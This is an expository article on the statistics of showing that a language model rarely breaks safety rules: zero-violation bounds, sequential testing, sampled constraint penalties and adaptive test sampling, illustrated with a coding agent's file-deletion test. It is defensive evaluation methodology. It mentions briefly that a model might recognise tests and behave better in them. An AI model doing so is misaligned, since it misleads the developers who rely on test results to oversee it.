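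Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue that no prior is neutral when the count is zero, so people should use what they know. In their example, 167 patients receive a new contrast agent for X-rays, and none has a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the risk. But the older agent causes such reactions in 0.15% of patients, and a new one is unlikely to be many times worse. A prior based on this knowledge lowers the limit to 0.11%.

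They also show that a cautious limit on an error rate can lead to a risky decision, because it can make an alarm look less serious than it is. A screening test for a rare disorder had given about 13,000 correct negative results when it flagged its first baby, the daughter of one of the authors. The rule of three puts the test's false-positive rate at no more than 3 in 13,000. Using that limit, the chance that the baby was ill is 1.8%, but using the authors' best estimate of the rate, 1 in 14,000, it is 5.3%.

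The same thing could happen with a judge that has raised no false alarms on 13,000 clean outputs. A developer who assumes the highest false-alarm rate consistent with that record will be too quick to dismiss the judge's first alarm. The upper limit is the right number for deciding whether a violation rate is acceptable, but to decide whether an alarm is real, the developer needs the best estimate of the judge's false-alarm rate.

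### Why testing alone can't show very high reliability

Engineers faced this problem earlier with aircraft software. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a requirement that a system have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this requirement runs for an average of about 10 billion hours before it fails. Observing one failure would take about 1.1 million years on average with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

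Fixing bugs during testing doesn't help enough. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to data from an experiment in which each removed bug made a program more reliable. For one program, the trend reached the required reliability after 23 bugs were removed, but finding the 23rd would have taken about 340,000 years. Bugs that often cause failures show up early, so the ones that remain are those that rarely cause a failure.

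Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion with Bayesian methods. If a program has run for t hours without failing, and the observer had no useful knowledge beforehand, it has only a 50:50 chance of running for another t hours without failing.

With a uniform prior on the violation rate, after n clean checks the probability that the next m outputs are all clean is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 3,000 clean checks, the chance of at least one violation in the next 3,000 outputs is therefore about even. If users then generate a million outputs a day, the chance that the first day passes without a violation is about 0.3%. The uniform prior is pessimistic, but 3,000 checks still provide very little information about a million outputs.

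A language model is easier to test than an aircraft in one respect, because a developer can run thousands of copies of it in parallel. This makes testing 3 million chat answers expensive but possible. Butler and Finelli assumed real-time testing when they arrived at a million years, and they accepted that a slow system that can be tested quickly is an exception. Methods such as importance sampling, which make rare violations more frequent during testing, can reduce the number of answers needed.

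Faster testing still leaves doubt about the tests themselves. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) noted that cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. Confidence then depended on whether the test set-up and the program that judged the results could be trusted. More clean checks can't remove that doubt, because a program that can't detect some violations also produces a clean record.

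### How other evidence can carry part of the load

Besides test results, developers can draw on what they know about how they built a system, how similar systems behaved, and which safeguards surround it. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) calculated how much this kind of knowledge can reduce the testing needed.

Their method, called conservative Bayesian inference, doesn't ask for a complete prior. It asks for one statement, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is at or below the engineering goal ε". It then considers every prior that fits the statement and uses the one that gives the least favourable answer. If θ is the confidence in the goal and p is the higher rate that the assessor wants to rule out, then after n clean trials the confidence that the rate is no more than p is at least about

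θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

The worst case puts all of the doubt just above p, where a clean record is least effective at removing it.

Zhao and colleagues asked how many miles self-driving cars would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are as safe as human drivers. The classical calculation gives 275 million miles. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than humans needs 69 million, while one who is 10% confident needs 476 million.

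The reduction in checks would be similar for the deletion test. Suppose the developer's goal is a rate of one in 100,000, and it wants to support the claim that the rate is no more than one in 1,000. The rule of three requires 2,995 clean checks. Someone with 90% prior confidence that the goal has been met needs only about 755, but a sceptic with 10% confidence needs about 5,200. No number of checks supports a limit below the goal, because the prior contains no information about rates lower than that.

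Finding grounds for 90% confidence is harder. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that a thousand hours of testing can justify belief in a median time to failure of a million hours only if the tester nearly believed it at the start. A good track record doesn't justify such strong belief. If a development method has succeeded on all n previous products, and nothing else is known, the expected chance of success on the next one is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Five good models in a row would give the sixth an expected 86% chance of being good, and only if it is similar to the others.

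A more promising approach is to design the system so that nobody has to trust the complicated part so much. Littlewood and Strigini recommend separate, simple safety mechanisms, and mention that British guidelines for nuclear plants did not allow anyone to assume a failure probability better than one in 10,000 for safety-critical software. Similarly, a developer could run a coding agent inside a small program that blocks any deletion the user hasn't approved. If the agent attempts a forbidden deletion in fewer than one in 1,000 outputs, and the blocker fails in fewer than one in 1,000 attempts, then a file is lost in fewer than one in a million outputs. Supporting the two smaller claims takes about 6,000 clean checks instead of 3 million. (Each claim has a 5% risk of error, so the combined confidence is at least 90%.)

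This multiplication works only if the blocker is as reliable on the agent's actual attempts as on those in the test. The agent might tend to attempt the same unusual commands that the blocker misses. Butler and Finelli objected to this step in arguments for backup software, because showing that two components fail independently at very low rates takes as much testing as showing the original claim. The structural argument is therefore strongest where the blocker is simple enough to check by reading it or by mathematical proof. Nobody can yet check a network with billions of weights in that way, so evidence about the model itself must still come mostly from testing.

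### Adding up checks from different training steps

In the sampled scheme, the deletion test checks an average of one output per step. Collecting 3,000 checks therefore takes about 3,000 steps, and the model changes at each step.

If the violation rates at successive checks are q₁, q₂, and so on up to q_n, the chance of a clean record is (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − q_n), which is at most (1 − q̄)^n, where q̄ is the average rate. The rule of three therefore still applies to the average rate over the versions that the test checked, but not to the rate of the last version, which is the one people will use.

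Suppose the deletion test runs throughout training and finds nothing in 10,000 checks. The average violation rate is then below about 0.03%. But if the model never deleted files during the first 9,900 checks and did so in 1% of outputs during the last 100, the average would be only 0.01%, and the test would still have a 37% chance of finding nothing. The released model's violation rate would be 33 times the limit calculated from all 10,000 checks. If the developer counts only the 20 outputs checked on the final checkpoint, the limit is 13.9%, which is valid but too high to be very useful. This is the statistical reason for running a full sweep before release, with many outputs per test.

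*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes recent work that uses a vehicle's record from before a software update to support claims about the vehicle afterwards, assuming that the update was an improvement. That may be reasonable for a small repair that engineers understand. The assumption is much harder to justify for a training step, since DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on factual questions fell between two checkpoints. Zhao and colleagues argue more narrowly that, for self-driving cars, a constant failure rate may be an acceptable approximation if a fixed safety subsystem determines it, even while the learned parts keep changing. This argument would apply to a deletion blocker that stays the same throughout training, but not to the model whose actions it restricts.

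Checks can also repeat what other checks have already shown. If 3,000 outputs come from 150 prompts with 20 outputs each, and the prompt alone decides whether the model misbehaves, the developer has made only 150 independent checks, and the upper limit on the violation rate is 2% instead of 0.1%. Real cases usually fall between these two limits.

In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) found that a clean record can support less confidence than a record with a few failures when the assessor isn't sure whether successive trials are independent. A system whose failures come in rare, long bursts also produces a long clean run before its first burst, but a few isolated failures are evidence against such bursts. They also found that an assessor who starts with too little confidence may gain nothing from testing, because good results will eventually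 lower the confidence that a cautious assessor can justify.

A developer can prevent some of these problems by keeping detailed records. Salako and Muhammad showed that if a log records only that a failure happened, not its type, even a deliberately cautious analysis can produce dangerously optimistic claims. It would make sense to store the checkpoint, prompt and type of violation with every safety test result, so that analysts don't later have to treat different cases as the same.

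### Looking at the results more than once

Developers usually watch results as they arrive and stop when they have seen enough, rather than setting the number of checks in advance. Whether this invalidates the statistics depends on what they do when they find a violation.

As long as the record contains no violations, looking at it repeatedly doesn't make the rule-of-three limit less reliable. The limit can fall below the true violation rate only if the model first passes a certain number of checks without a violation, and the limit is set so that the chance of this is at most 5%, however often anyone looks at the record.

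A clean record can mislead if the developer makes a small repair after each violation and starts counting again from zero. If the true rate is 0.1% and the repairs achieve nothing, each new attempt has about a 5% chance of reaching 3,000 clean checks. The developer will reach that target after about 19,000 checks on average, with a model no safer than before. Littlewood and Strigini add that a repair can introduce a new fault, so the record from before the repair doesn't guarantee even the old level of reliability.

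Keeping the violations in the count doesn't solve the problem if the developer recalculates an ordinary limit after every output. Suppose the developer wants to show that the rate is below 1% and stops as soon as the 95% Clopper-Pearson limit drops below that. This happens at 299 outputs with no violations, 473 with one, 628 with two and 773 with three. A model with a rate of exactly 1% should pass at most 5% of the time, but with these four chances it passes about 11% of the time. If the developer keeps testing indefinitely, it will eventually pass.

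A confidence sequence avoids this. It is a series of intervals, one computed after each check, with at least a 95% probability that all of them contain the true rate. The developer can therefore look at the results at any time and stop for any reason.

One simple version works as follows. After n checks with k violations, take any candidate rate q and calculate the probability of exactly k violations:

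P = [n! / (k!(n − k)!)] q^k (1 − q)^(n − k).

Keep q in the interval if (n + 1)P is at least 0.05, and drop it otherwise.

To see why, imagine a gambler who starts with $1, believes that the rate isn't q, and spreads the money evenly over bets on all possible rates. The odds are set so that they would be fair if the rate were q. After n checks the gambler has 1/[(n + 1)P] dollars. If q is the true rate, the gambler can't expect to profit, and a theorem by the mathematician Jean Ville shows that the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most one in 20. So if the gambler does get past $20, q is probably not the true rate.

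Suppose the deletion test finds four violations in 2,000 outputs from one checkpoint. For q = 1%, P is about 0.0000129. Multiplying that by 2,001 gives 0.026, which is less than 0.05, so the developer can rule out a rate of 1%. Repeating this for other values of q gives an upper limit of 0.96%. If the developer had planned in advance to look only once, after 2,000 outputs, the limit would have been 0.46%.

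Being able to check at any time therefore roughly doubles the limit in this example. The difference is even larger when there are no violations. This sequence then needs 984 clean outputs to rule out a rate of 1%, while the rule of three needs 299. A developer who expects few violations can reduce the number of outputs needed by having the gambler put more money on low rates. However, the developer must fix the weighting before the first check, and the method still assumes independent outputs from an unchanged model.

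### Error bars on model evaluations

Until recently, many published evaluations of language models gave a score without a margin of error. Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes the standard remedy. If a model gets a share p of n questions right, the standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, and the 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of p. Miller also advised researchers to treat questions about the same text as a cluster, and found that doing so could make the standard error more than three times as large.

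The formula fails for a clean record because an observed violation rate of zero makes the standard error zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) criticised the approach in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the usual interval for large samples.) They recommended Bayesian intervals and other methods designed for small samples.

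When violations are rare, a few hundred checks are far too few to make the usual confidence interval formula reliable, because its accuracy depends on the number of violations found. With one violation in 3,000 outputs, the formula gives a 95% interval from −0.03% to 0.10%. A negative rate is impossible, and the exact upper limit is 0.19%, almost twice as high.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) had the same difficulty with perfect scores in *Humanity's First Exam*. They tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, grouped into 136 families of four closely related questions. They usually estimated uncertainty by resampling whole families to account for clustering. But on one measure most models scored 100%, so every resample also gave 100%. For that measure they used the Wilson interval, which still works when the observed score is 0% or 100%, and got a range of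 97.3% to 100% for the true score.

### Passing once and passing every time

Kelly and colleagues' main finding is that a high average can hide unreliable performance. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. But they answered all four questions in a family correctly on all four tries for an average of only 86% of families.

Small differences between models also grew. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure.

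The drop would be even larger if every try had the same independent chance of failure. GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8% right on one try, so it would then have passed only about 70% of families (0.978^16), but it passed 92.4%. Its failures were concentrated in a few questions that it got wrong nearly every time, so repeating a question four times lowered its score only from 97.8% to 97.5%. Failing one question barely predicted whether it would fail the others in the family. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always got wrong, and half from questions it sometimes got right.

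As with clustered violations, testing new prompts therefore reveals more than repeating old ones, even if the new prompts are only slight variations. The percentages don't apply to safety testing, because they are for wrong answers, not safety violations, and because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had already failed.

A model's chance of passing every test depends on how many outputs the developer samples. Suppose a model obeys each of 1,000 rules in 99.99% of outputs. Running every test with one output each would find no violations about 90% of the time. With 20 outputs per test, that falls to about 14%. A developer who requires zero violations will therefore accept most models of this quality when sampling one output per test, but reject most when sampling 20. It is better to set a limit for each violation rate, and then sample enough outputs to test whether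 the model stays within it.

### When the sampled constraints also shape the solution

So far, the checks have only measured a finished model. In optimisation, people often use a random sample of constraints to find the solution itself, and then want to know how well it obeys the constraints they left out. Giuseppe Calafiore, Marco Campi and Simone Garatti developed a theory for this, called the scenario approach.

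An engineer must choose d numbers, such as the settings of a controller, to minimise an objective. There may be infinitely many constraints, one for each possible gust of wind. The engineer draws N of them at random and finds the solution that minimises the objective while satisfying those N. The problem must be convex, which means roughly that any point on a straight line between two acceptable solutions is also acceptable, and that any local minimum of the objective is also a global minimum.

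Let V be the probability that the solution violates a newly drawn constraint. Campi and Garatti proved in 2008 that, if the draws are independent and the problem always has a single best solution, the probability that V exceeds a chosen share ε is at most

β = Σ [N! / (i!(N − i)!)] ε^i (1 − ε)^(N − i), summed from i = 0 to d − 1.

The result doesn't depend on how the constraints are distributed. It holds because at most d of the N constraints determine the solution. The engineer could remove any of the others and get the same answer, so they are much like tests that the solution has passed.

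A simpler formula is sufficient to find a suitable N:

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d).

With d = 10, a permitted share of ε = 1% and β = 10^−6, this gives 200 × (13.8 + 10), or about 4,800 constraints. Using the full sum lowers the number needed to about 3,260. The engineer can then be almost certain that the solution violates no more than 1% of all constraints.

The theorem guarantees only that the solution obeys most constraints. If there are a million equally likely constraints, the solution may violate 1% of them, or 10,000. The guarantee doesn't depend on how serious a violation would be. A gust that would destroy the aircraft can be among the 1%, and if such gusts are rare, the sample probably didn't include one.

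The guarantee gives no useful bound for neural networks. Here d would be the number of weights, so a network with 7 billion weights would need about 1.4 trillion constraints under the simple formula. If N is smaller than d, the full sum equals 1, and the theorem only bounds the chance of exceeding the permitted share at 100%. The problem also isn't convex, and training doesn't find a single best solution. Campi, Garatti and Federico Ramponi extended the theory to non-convex problems in 2018 by counting how many constraints the solution depended on after it was found. But almost every training example shifts a network's weights a little, so that count could be close to N, which would again leave no useful bound.

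Fresh tests avoid this difficulty. The developer finishes training, fixes the weights, then draws new constraints at random and checks one output for each. The number of weights no longer matters, because the new constraints weren't used to choose them. The formula is again (1 − ε)^N, and 1,375 clean checks are enough to show, with the same confidence of 1 − 10^−6, that a random check would find a violation less than 1% of the time. This assumes that the model doesn't recognise the tests and behave better in them. If the developer uses the results in further training, the next version needs new tests.

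## Updating a model on a random subset of its constraints

In the scenario approach, an engineer draws one sample of constraints and solves the whole problem with it. Training takes thousands of small steps, so a developer can instead draw a new sample at each step. Each update ignores most of the constraints, but every constraint is eventually sampled. Mathematicians have studied this method closely for constraints that are exact formulas, and their results help show which violations sampling leaves in place and for how long.

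### One update with one constraint

The general problem is to choose numbers x, such as a model's weights, that minimize an objective f(x) while satisfying m constraints, c₁(x) ≤ 0 through c_m(x) ≤ 0. If c_i(x) is positive, x violates constraint i by that amount.

The textbook method moves x a short way down the slope of f and then projects it, which means replacing it with the nearest point that satisfies all m constraints. With a million constraints, finding that point can cost far more than the step itself. Nedić (2011), in *Random algorithms for convex minimization problems*, analysed a cheaper method that corrects x for one randomly drawn constraint at a time. Wang and Bertsekas (2013), in *Incremental Constraint Projection-Proximal Methods for Nonsmooth Convex Optimization*, extended it to objectives that are themselves sampled. One update has two parts:

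z = x − α∇f(x)

new x = z − β(z − P_i(z))

∇f(x) is the gradient, the direction in which f rises fastest, and α is the step size. P_i(z) is the point nearest to z that satisfies the drawn constraint i. With β = 1, the update moves z to that point. If z already satisfies constraint i, the second line changes nothing.

Suppose the objective is (x − 3)² + (y − 3)², and the constraints are x ≤ 1 and y ≤ 2. The best permitted point is (1, 2). With α = 0.1, the first line moves this point to (1.4, 2.2), which violates both constraints. If the draw picks x ≤ 1, the second line moves the point to (1, 2.2), and y is still too high by 0.2. If later draws also miss y ≤ 2, y keeps drifting towards 3, reaching 2.67 after five steps and 2.99 after 20. A developer who runs 50 of 1,000 tests per step leaves each test unchecked for about 20 steps on average.

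A penalty pushes x towards satisfying the constraint instead of projecting it:

new x = x − α(∇f(x) + γ∇max(0, c_i(x)))

The number γ sets the strength of the push. Neural-network training mostly relies on penalties or rewards, because nobody can compute the nearest set of weights that obeys a rule such as never deleting files without permission.

### The strength and noise of a sampled penalty

If a constraint's penalty applies at only a share s of steps, its average strength falls to s times its full strength, which can make it too weak to prevent violations. Suppose that violating a rule improves the objective by 1 per unit of violation, and that the penalty worsens it by 10 per unit. Applied at every step, the penalty outweighs the gain from violating the rule. At s = 0.05, the penalty averages only 0.5 per unit, so training will tend to increase the violation.

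Even without sampling, a penalty may have to be very strong. Cotter, Gupta and Pfeifer (2015), in *A Light Touch for Heavily Constrained SGD*, proved that a large enough penalty weight γ leaves no violations at the optimum of a convex problem. But constraints can push in opposing directions and partly cancel out, which raises the γ needed. When the constraints require 1,000 numbers to be in ascending order, their formula gives a γ of more than 999 times the objective's steepest slope.

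To make up for sampling, the developer can multiply each sampled penalty by 1/s. Let g be the gradient of one constraint's penalty. The update then contains g/s with probability s and zero otherwise, so the average is s × g/s = g, as it should be. The variance is the average of the square minus the square of the average:

s(g/s)² − g² = g²(1 − s)/s.

At s = 0.05, the variance is 19g² and the standard deviation is about 4.4 times g. The constraint has no effect on 19 steps out of 20, and on the remaining step its effect is 20 times the normal size.

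Averaging over N steps divides the variance by N. The standard deviation is still 44% of g after 100 steps and takes about 1,900 steps to fall to 10%. The total correction is therefore close to right for a lasting violation, but may be far too large or too small for a brief one.

Developers often cap the size of an update so that one unusual batch can't destabilise the model. A cap of 5g would cut each push of 20g to a quarter of its size. The average over all steps would then fall from g to 0.25g, so the reweighting would no longer fully correct for the sampling.

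The noise also depends on how many constraints push the model in the same direction. If all 1,000 have the same gradient, the gradients of any 50, each multiplied by 20, add up to exactly the right total. The noise is worst when only one constraint pushes the model in a given direction. Sampled penalties should therefore correct a fault that violates many constraints, such as general carelessness, more smoothly than a fault that violates only one.

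### What convergence theorems guarantee

Wang and Bertsekas proved that, with probability 1, their method converges to an optimal solution that satisfies every constraint. The theorem requires a convex problem. If constraints are drawn at random, each must also have at least a fixed minimum chance of being drawn at every step, whatever happened before, so that an endless run draws each one infinitely often.

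The step size α must shrink towards zero, but slowly enough that the sum of all the step sizes is infinite, as with α = 1/k at step k. Smaller steps also limit the drift between visits to a constraint. In the two-constraint example, 20 missed steps in a row move y from 2 to 2.99 with α = 0.1, but only to 2.04 with α = 0.001.

A real training run stops after a finite number of steps, and the theorem doesn't say how large the remaining violations are by then. Wang and Bertsekas noted that nobody had a convergence rate for general convex problems with sampled constraints. Their analysis shows that the guaranteed average progress per step towards satisfying all the constraints is proportional to 1/m. For step sizes that don't shrink to zero, Nedić proved only bounds on the expected distance from the permitted region.

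More recent theory gives figures for finite runs. In *Randomized Feasibility Methods for Constrained Optimization with Adaptive Step Sizes*, Chakraborty and Nedić (2026) analysed a method that follows each step on the objective with N corrections, each for one randomly drawn constraint. Their upper limit on the expected distance from the permitted region shrinks by a factor of (1 − r)^(N/2). If every constraint is equally likely to be drawn, r is at most 1/m, where m is the number of constraints. With 1,000 constraints, halving the limit therefore takes at least 1,386 draws, or 28 rounds of 50. With a million constraints, it takes about 1.4 million draws. The resulting point may still violate some constraints.

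Drawing several constraints at once can speed up convergence. *Random Multi-Constraint Projection* (2015) describes methods that project onto a small random subset of the constraints at each step, and Nedić and Necoara (2019) derived convergence rates that show when a larger subset is faster.

Sampling also delays methods that adjust penalties during training. Many of them raise a constraint's penalty γ each time they find a violation and lower it later. Suppose each check that finds a violation adds 0.1 to γ, and γ must reach 2 before the violation stops. The 20 checks needed take 20 steps with full testing and about 400 with s = 0.05. The penalty is just as slow to come down, so the model may stay overcautious long after the violation stops.

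### Low average violation, high worst violation

A reweighted sample estimates the average violation across all constraints, which can hide a complete failure on one of them. A model that breaks one of 1,000 rules in every output and never breaks the others has an average violation rate of 0.1%, the same as a model that breaks each rule once in 1,000 outputs.

*Minimizing the Maximal Loss* (Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler, 2016) argues for training on the worst error instead of the average, because a low average can hide failures on rare examples. If an unusual kind of input makes up less than 1% of the data, a model with an average error of 1% may get most of those inputs wrong. The paper's example is a face detector that has to reject a watermelon, which has the oval shape of a face and something that looks like eyes. Engineers also use this kind of worst-case objective in robust optimisation,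 as *Thinking Inside the Ball* (2021) notes.

Their algorithm keeps a weight for every training example and raises it whenever the model gets that example wrong. It draws half of its samples uniformly at random and half according to the weights. They tested it on a face detector with 710,642 parameters and about 246,000 training images. They had first removed every image that an earlier network of the same design got wrong, so a perfect training score was possible. Their algorithm reached zero training errors after 30 passes through the data, while uniform sampling still had a training error rate of 0.13% after 14,000 passes. On new images, the error rate was 0.14% for their algorithm and 0.35% for uniform sampling.

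Training with uniform sampling slows down because the model already gets nearly all the sampled examples right. At an error rate of 0.13%, only one image in 769 is still very useful for training, so one appears in a batch of 64 about every 12 steps. With the new algorithm, about 32 images in each batch are useful. Violations of safety rules are often at least this rare, so training on uniformly sampled outputs could slow down in the same way.

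The disadvantage of minimising the worst error is that one bad example can ruin the result. If an image of a face is labelled "not a face", the algorithm will concentrate on it and distort the model to fit it. One remedy that Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler describe is to train on a small random subset that probably contains no bad examples. But the subset must still include enough of the rare but valid examples. In the case they work out, these outnumber the bad ones by about 4,600 to one. A safety rule with a faulty judge poses a similar hazard, because the rule with the most recorded violations may be the one the judge applies wrongly.

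Cotter and colleagues applied the same idea to constraints in an algorithm called LightTouch. It keeps a probability for each constraint, draws one constraint according to those probabilities and applies its penalty. It then checks a few others at random and raises the probabilities of those with large violations. For constraints it doesn't check, it uses the last recorded violation, which may be out of date.

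For high accuracy, the main term in the number of checks grows with the logarithm of the number of constraints, m. For a million constraints, the logarithm is about 14. A second term grows with m itself, but it matters less as the required accuracy rises. *Monotonic Calibrated Interpolated Look-Up Tables* (2015) reports that LightTouch generally converged faster than an approximate projection method and gave similar results, but was more complicated to program.

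The solution may violate constraints throughout a LightTouch run, but a single full projection at the end removes any remaining violations. No such operation exists for a language model's rules, so a developer who trains with sampled penalties can't count on removing violations at the end.

### Drawing recently violated constraints more often

LightTouch also has to update a million probabilities at every step when there are a million constraints. Müller, Dimitrieski and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Constraint Sampling for Stochastic Gradient Methods in Constrained Optimization*, proposed a simpler method that needs only a short list of recently violated constraints. The list, which they call the important set, starts empty. Each step works as follows:

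1. With probability η, draw a constraint at random from the important set. Otherwise, or if the set is empty, draw from the full list.
2. Check whether the current x violates this constraint or comes within a tiny margin of doing so.
3. If it does, add the constraint to the set, or keep it there, and reset its counter to zero.
4. If it doesn't, and the draw came from the set, add one to the counter. Remove the constraint once the counter passes a threshold.
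5. Update x with the objective's gradient and the drawn constraint.

The threshold for dropping a constraint rises during the run. With the main settings, a constraint last violated at step 1,000 leaves the set after 64 draws in a row without a violation, while one last violated at step 1,000,000 needs about 4,000. The set is meant to settle on the active constraints, which the best solution only just satisfies and which keep it where it is.

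Müller and colleagues first tested the method on artificial problems with 100 unknowns. One had 200,000 constraints, another had a million, and a third had the original 200,000 plus 1,000 more placed very close to the solution. They set η to 0.5, combined the method with four existing update rules and repeated each test 101 times. The final distance from the best solution was on average about 100 times smaller than with uniform draws for three of the update rules, and 10 to 100 times smaller for the fourth. The method worked about as well with a million constraints as with 200,000, and it always added less than 10% to the computing time.

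The settings show how much stronger a penalty must be when it seldom applies. Müller and colleagues tuned each combination separately, and for one penalty method they chose a penalty weight 6,000 times as large for uniform draws as for adaptive draws.

Another experiment used the Dubins car, a standard simplified model of a vehicle that drives forward and steers. The task was to learn a control barrier function, which gives safe states a positive number and unsafe states a negative one, so that a controller can keep the car in safe states. The constraints came from the recorded states. After ten million steps, the worst remaining violation was about three to ten times smaller than with uniform sampling.

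The paper gives an informal argument that the set will eventually contain exactly the active constraints, but it does not prove convergence and leaves the full analysis to a later paper. The authors report checking this in one case, and it held. All the tests used constraints that were linear in the unknowns, including the car test, where the barrier function was a weighted sum of fixed functions. The authors name a neural-network version as future work.

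### The wait outside the set

Drawing more often from the important set means drawing less often from everything else. With η = 0.9 and a million constraints, each draw has a 0.1 × 1/1,000,000 chance, or one in 10 million, of picking a given constraint outside the set. If x starts to violate that constraint, the method needs 10 million draws on average to detect the violation. Uniform sampling needs one million, and the tested setting of η = 0.5 needs two million.

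Updating on a random subset of constraints may do little harm in a convex problem with shrinking steps, because the solution moves less and less and few new violations appear late in the run. Language-model training has no such guarantee, and a model can learn a bad behavior at any point.

In the running example of 1,000 tests and 50 draws per step, setting η = 0.9 would assign 45 draws to tests with recent violations and five to the whole suite. If no more than 45 tests have recent violations, each of them can run at every step. A test without recent violations would run about once every 200 steps instead of once every 20. If the model begins to delete files in one output in 1,000, the mean delay in catching this would rise from about 1,000 steps to about 10,000, which is the length of the whole run.

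Choosing η therefore means guessing whether the next violation will be a recurring problem, which favors a high value, or a new one, which favors a low value.

### Searching for the worst violation

A developer can search for the most violated constraint instead of waiting for a random draw to hit a violated one. Cutting-plane methods do this in rounds. They solve the problem with a small subset of the constraints, search the rest for the one that the solution violates most, add it to the subset and solve again. When a search finds no violation, the solution satisfies every constraint, including the many that were never added to the subset.

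Wang and Bertsekas compared ways of choosing constraints on a problem with 1,000 constraints and 20 unknowns. Choosing the constraint furthest from being satisfied at each step clearly worked best, and random draws did slightly better than a fixed rotation. With the furthest constraint, the guaranteed progress per step also no longer shrank as the number of constraints, m, grew. But finding that constraint means checking all of them, so each step takes about m times as much computation.

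A full search of a million constraints takes as many checks as uniform sampling needs on average to find one particular violation, and it is certain to find every violation. A developer who uses adaptive sampling with η = 0.9 could add a full search every million steps. This would double the number of checks, but the developer would find any new violation that persists in at most a million steps, compared with an average of 10 million without the search.

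Hard-example mining is the machine-learning counterpart of cutting-plane methods. The developer runs the model on a large pool of examples, collects those it gets wrong and trains on them more heavily. Because this can miss any failure that isn't in the pool, finding no failures is weaker evidence than finding no violated constraints in the last search of a cutting-plane method.

That method's guarantee also depends on a search that can find the worst case. An engineer with a good formula for the effect of wind on an aircraft can sometimes calculate the worst gust exactly. A search for the prompt that makes a language model behave worst may find very bad cases, but it can't rule out a worse one.

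### Sampled models and rollouts in safe reinforcement learning

In robotics, a violation during training can damage a real machine, so some methods aim to satisfy the constraints at every stage of learning. These methods also use samples, but they require the policy to satisfy the constraints for every item in the sample before it acts or its weights change.

In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied a robot that can't predict exactly how its surroundings will respond to its actions. Their algorithm samples many models of the surroundings that fit prior knowledge, and uses incoming data to rule out implausible behaviour in each. Before every episode, it looks for a policy whose expected cost stays within a limit under all of these models. It sets this limit slightly below the real one to allow for the difference between the closest model and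 reality.

The guarantee holds if at least one sampled model is close enough to the truth. If each model has a chance p of being close enough, then by the rule of three, sampling about 3/p models gives 95% confidence that at least one is. That is 3,000 models if p is one in 1,000. Vignola and colleagues say that the number can be large in theory, but that far fewer were enough in practice.

In simulations of a swinging pendulum and a pole balanced on a cart, the algorithm stayed within the cost limit throughout training. A version that applied the limit only to the average model exceeded the limit in both tasks. The algorithm was also used to train a small race car to drive around a stack of tyres, with an ensemble of neural networks in place of the statistical models covered by the proof. The car started from a policy learned from earlier recordings and stayed within the limit throughout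 three training runs.

The proof assumes a known limit on how wrong the starting model can be, and at least one policy that is safe from the beginning. It covers only the expected cost over an episode, so with a cost limit of 1, a crash with a cost of 100 can still happen in one episode out of 100.

*Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection* (Cao, Borrelli and Joa, 2025) applies safety checks to weight updates. Training starts from a simple controller already known to be safe, plus a neural network that at first adds nothing. The algorithm records how recent changes to the weights affected each safety measurement on a set of test rollouts. It uses these records to estimate which changes are safe, then replaces each proposed update with the nearest one that it expects to pass. It then reruns the checks and, if the new weights fail, makes the estimate more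 cautious and tries again.

If the starting policy is safe and every accepted update keeps it safe, every resulting policy is safe too. That argument covers only the situations tested. Cao and colleagues test a curated set of dangerous scenarios instead of checking exhaustively, and leave the best way to choose them for future work. In one experiment, they trained a network to copy a curve that went outside a permitted range, and checked the network's output against the range at 64 points. The network followed the curve within the range and levelled off at the limit. Training with an ordinary penalty still allowed violations.

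For a language-model developer, the closest equivalent would be to run a fixed test suite in full at every step and reject any update that fails. The suite would have to be small, because each step needs at least two rounds of checks.

### When a judge measures the violations

Most of the theorems above assume that each constraint has a formula and that its violation at any point can be calculated exactly. Rules for language models, including those used as training signals, rarely allow this. A developer sees only a judge's verdicts on a handful of outputs, which give a rough estimate of the violation rate even if every verdict is correct. Neural networks also aren't convex. The proofs therefore don't carry over, although the methods may still be useful.

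Noise makes a search for the rule a model breaks most often unreliable. Suppose a model breaks each of 1,000 rules in exactly 1% of outputs, and the developer checks 20 outputs per rule. By chance, about one rule will show three or more violations, an apparent rate of at least 15%. The developer might train on that rule first, even though it is no worse than the others. Checking another 300 outputs on the few rules that look worst would usually reveal this.

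Adaptive sampling can also drop a constraint that the model still violates. If the model deletes files in one output in 1,000, a deletion test with 20 outputs finds no violation 98% of the time. At step 1,000, the method of Müller and colleagues removes a constraint after 64 draws without a violation. The model has a 28% chance of passing the deletion test 64 times in a row, and the method would then remove the test even though the model still deletes files.

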